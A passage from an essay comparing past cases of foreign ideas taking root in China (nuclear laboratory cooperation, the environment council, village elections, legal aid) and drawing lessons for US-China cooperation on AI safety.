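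A formal programme began in the mid-1990s. Washington restricted it to subjects such as protecting nuclear material from theft, and in June 1998 the two sides jointly demonstrated the technology in Beijing. The following year a congressional committee published the Cox Report, which concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. The Chinese government then ended the cooperation between weapons institutes. Hecker thinks that the United States lost one of its few ways of learning about the Chinese programme, while China carried on without the Americans and kept working with Russia. He ran one of the laboratories that the report accused of lax security, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he accepts that spying helped China.

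The civilian work continued. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and they became the core of China's system for tracking nuclear material. Later cooperation led to a nuclear security training centre, which opened in Beijing in 2016.

Hecker moved to Stanford and continued the discussions with money from two American foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation. In 2004 his Chinese colleagues told him that nuclear terrorism wasn't a problem in China. They changed their minds after several visits and workshops, and Chinese agencies worked with American ones to secure nuclear sites before the 2008 Olympics. Repeated contact helped change how these experts saw the risk, but the September 11 attacks and the approaching Games also gave them separate reasons to take it seriously.

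#### The Soviet precedent

Panofsky modelled his Chinese talks on earlier ones with Soviet scientists. Emanuel Adler, a scholar of international relations, argued in 1992 that a small community of American experts worked out the main ideas of arms control, won over their own government and then spread them to Moscow. Panofsky told his Chinese audience how such a group had helped to persuade the Soviets that limits on nuclear missiles made little sense without limits on defences against them. The two countries restricted missile defences by treaty in 1972. The United States, where the idea had come from, withdrew from the treaty thirty years later.

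Scientific exchange had its limits in the Soviet case too. At technical talks in Geneva in 1959, Panofsky found that whenever American and Soviet scientists disagreed, each side's position matched its government's political interests. Matthew Evangelista, who studied such exchanges in *Unarmed Forces*, found that scientists' organisations had the most influence when international and domestic conditions were already favourable.

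The Soviet Union also had few younger scientists who understood arms control. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* traces an annual training meeting, first held in September 1989, to an American and a Soviet physicist who worried about this shortage. Zhu began training his successors much earlier in the process.

### The environment council

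The China Council for International Cooperation on Environment and Development comes closest to joint leadership. The Chinese government founded it in 1992, and a Chinese leader of roughly vice-premier rank chairs it. Foreigners serve among the vice-chairs, and Chinese and foreign experts jointly lead its studies. The council sends its recommendations to China's cabinet. Canada has been the main foreign donor from the start, but the Chinese government also contributes, and China's environment ministry houses the secretariat.

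The idea had strong advocates inside the state. Qu Geping, who led China's environmental agency when the council began, had attended the first large United Nations conference on the environment, in 1972. Over time the party replaced much of the foreign vocabulary with its own phrase, "ecological civilisation" (生态文明), which China wrote into its constitution in 2018.

The council also kept meeting after a political dispute froze relations between Canada and China. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request, and China detained two Canadians within days. In August 2023, when few Canadian ministers were visiting China, Canada's environment minister, Steven Guilbeault, flew to Beijing for the council's annual session as one of its vice-chairs.

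The council's effect on policy is harder to judge. It had been giving advice for more than 20 years when Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution" in 2014. By then, people in Beijing could see the smog for themselves. The council gave officials worked-out options, but the smog probably did more to make them act. China also kept building coal power stations after the declaration.

### Village elections and legal aid

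Village elections are a useful comparison because the idea was largely Chinese. After the rural communes broke down, villagers in the southern region of Guangxi began choosing their own committees around 1980. Peng Zhen, a veteran party leader, saw elections as a way to restore order and restrain bad local officials, and the legislature passed a trial law in 1987. The Ministry of Civil Affairs, which ran the elections, welcomed foreign help. Three American organizations, the Ford Foundation, the Carter Center and the International Republican Institute, were among those that supported training or sent observers.

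Many of the foreigners hoped that voting would spread to townships and counties, but the leadership did not allow it. Between 2003 and 2005, protesters brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, and Chinese officials became much warier of foreign groups that worked on democracy. Villagers still elect a committee, but in recent years the party has pressed for its local secretary to head it as well.

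Legal aid in China developed through both a foreign-funded centre and a state system. In 1995 the lawyer Guo Jianmei founded a centre at Peking University that gave free legal help to women, with support from the Ford Foundation. The university cut its ties with the centre in 2010, and it closed in early 2016, a year before the Overseas NGO Law took effect. By then the justice ministry had built its own legal aid system, and the legislature passed a national Legal Aid Law in 2021. Poor defendants can therefore still get a lawyer, but the state decides what kinds of help to offer.

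### What the lasting ideas shared

| | Who invited whom | Who paid | Main Chinese advocates | What it became | When politics turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market economics | Reformist leaders invited economists | Chinese state bodies and the World Bank were the sponsors | Zhao Ziyang, Wu Jinglian | A market under state management | Zhao fell, but the idea became policy |
| Arms control talks | Americans proposed them, and the military leadership agreed | Foundations on one side, the state on the other | Zhu Guangya | A community of state experts | They paused after 1989 and resumed in 1991 |
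| Weapons laboratories | Chinese scientists invited Americans | Mainly the two governments | Yang Fujia, Hu Side | Better protection of nuclear material | Direct work ended in 1999, but civilian work continued |
| Environment council | The government invited foreign members | China, Canada and other donors | Qu Geping | "Ecological civilisation" | It kept meeting |
| Village elections | A ministry invited foreign groups | The state and foreign donors | Peng Zhen | Voting under closer party control | The foreign role shrank |
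| Legal aid centre | A Chinese lawyer sought support | Foreign foundations | Guo Jianmei | The state ran a separate system | The centre closed |

The successes alone can't show that an idea needs an invitation and a powerful Chinese advocate, because ideas that failed may have had them too, and people write fewer books about those. Suppose 40 foreign ideas reached Chinese ministries and ten lasted. Nine of those ten had a powerful advocate, but so did 27 of the 30 that failed. The share is 90% in both groups, so ideas with an advocate were no more likely to last than ideas without one.

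Village elections had a ministry's invitation, a party elder's support, a national law and even a Chinese origin, yet the political space for them still shrank. The laboratory programme had eager Chinese scientists and an obvious use. So none of these advantages is enough, though an idea might still struggle without them.

Two features better distinguish the ideas that lasted. First, these ideas helped the state do something it already wanted to do, without creating a rival centre of power. Managing inflation and guarding plutonium fit this description, but elections above village level did not. Second, the ideas had moved into Chinese institutions with their own staff and budgets before relations soured. Legal aid is the clearest example, because the state's version continued while the independent centre closed. The first feature relies partly on hindsight, since it is easier to say what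 the party wanted after seeing what it kept.

The witnesses are also a selected group. Panofsky and Hecker both wrote about programmes they had helped to build. Evan Medeiros, who co-wrote the study of China's arms control policy, is listed as a speaker in the Nautilus Institute's *Sixth ISODARCO-Beijing Seminar on Arms Control*, the programme for one of a series of meetings that Chinese weapons scientists helped to organise. All three knew the subject well, but Chinese officials who thought such meetings a waste of time have left far less for historians to read. A sceptic can also cite a 2020 review by Brad Roberts, summarised by Hecker, which found that semi-official nuclear talks with China had improved understanding but had not produced sustained changes in policy.

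### Where AI differs

Arms control moved slowly. More than eight years passed between Panofsky's first meeting and China's signature of the test ban in September 1996, about 14 times the seven-month gap that Epoch AI estimated between Chinese and American models. A dialogue on AI that took as long would end up discussing systems that were no longer in use. AI safety has a head start, because China already has researchers, a standards committee and official language on loss of control, whereas Panofsky waited three years for a Chinese counterpart to his committee.

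Money may matter more than speed. Gill and Medeiros found restraint much harder to secure on missiles, which have customers, than on nuclear warheads, which do not. In the 1980s, three Chinese research academies short of funds designed missiles specifically for export. Staff at one arms trading firm told the foreign ministry that raising money for China's modernisation should "claim precedence over all others". When the government promised Washington in 1997 to stop selling cruise missiles to Iran, some manufacturers objected, and American officials later suspected that China was interpreting the promise narrowly.

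AI companies resemble the missile exporters more than the warhead designers, and they will resist a rule that delays a profitable model much as the exporters did. A method that stops agents from ignoring their users should be received more like the *Bashan* ideas, which spread partly because they offered people a way to get richer.

The rivalry is also more direct now. In the late 1970s and 1980s Washington wanted China as a partner against the Soviet Union, and none of the economists on the *Bashan* stood to lose if China grew. Even the American and Chinese weapons scientists were far from equals, since the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China about 45. Today an American who helps a Chinese laboratory control its AI agents may also be helping a competitor sell them.

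This makes another Cox Report quite likely. The nuclear spying case began with documents that a Chinese informant gave the CIA in 1995. It did not arise from the joint work on protecting nuclear material, but the scandal ended the weapons institutes' part in that work. A large theft of American model weights could similarly end cooperation on AI safety, even if no safety researcher was involved. The work that survived after 1999 was in civilian institutes, so a joint AI test is more likely to last at a university than at a laboratory with military contracts.
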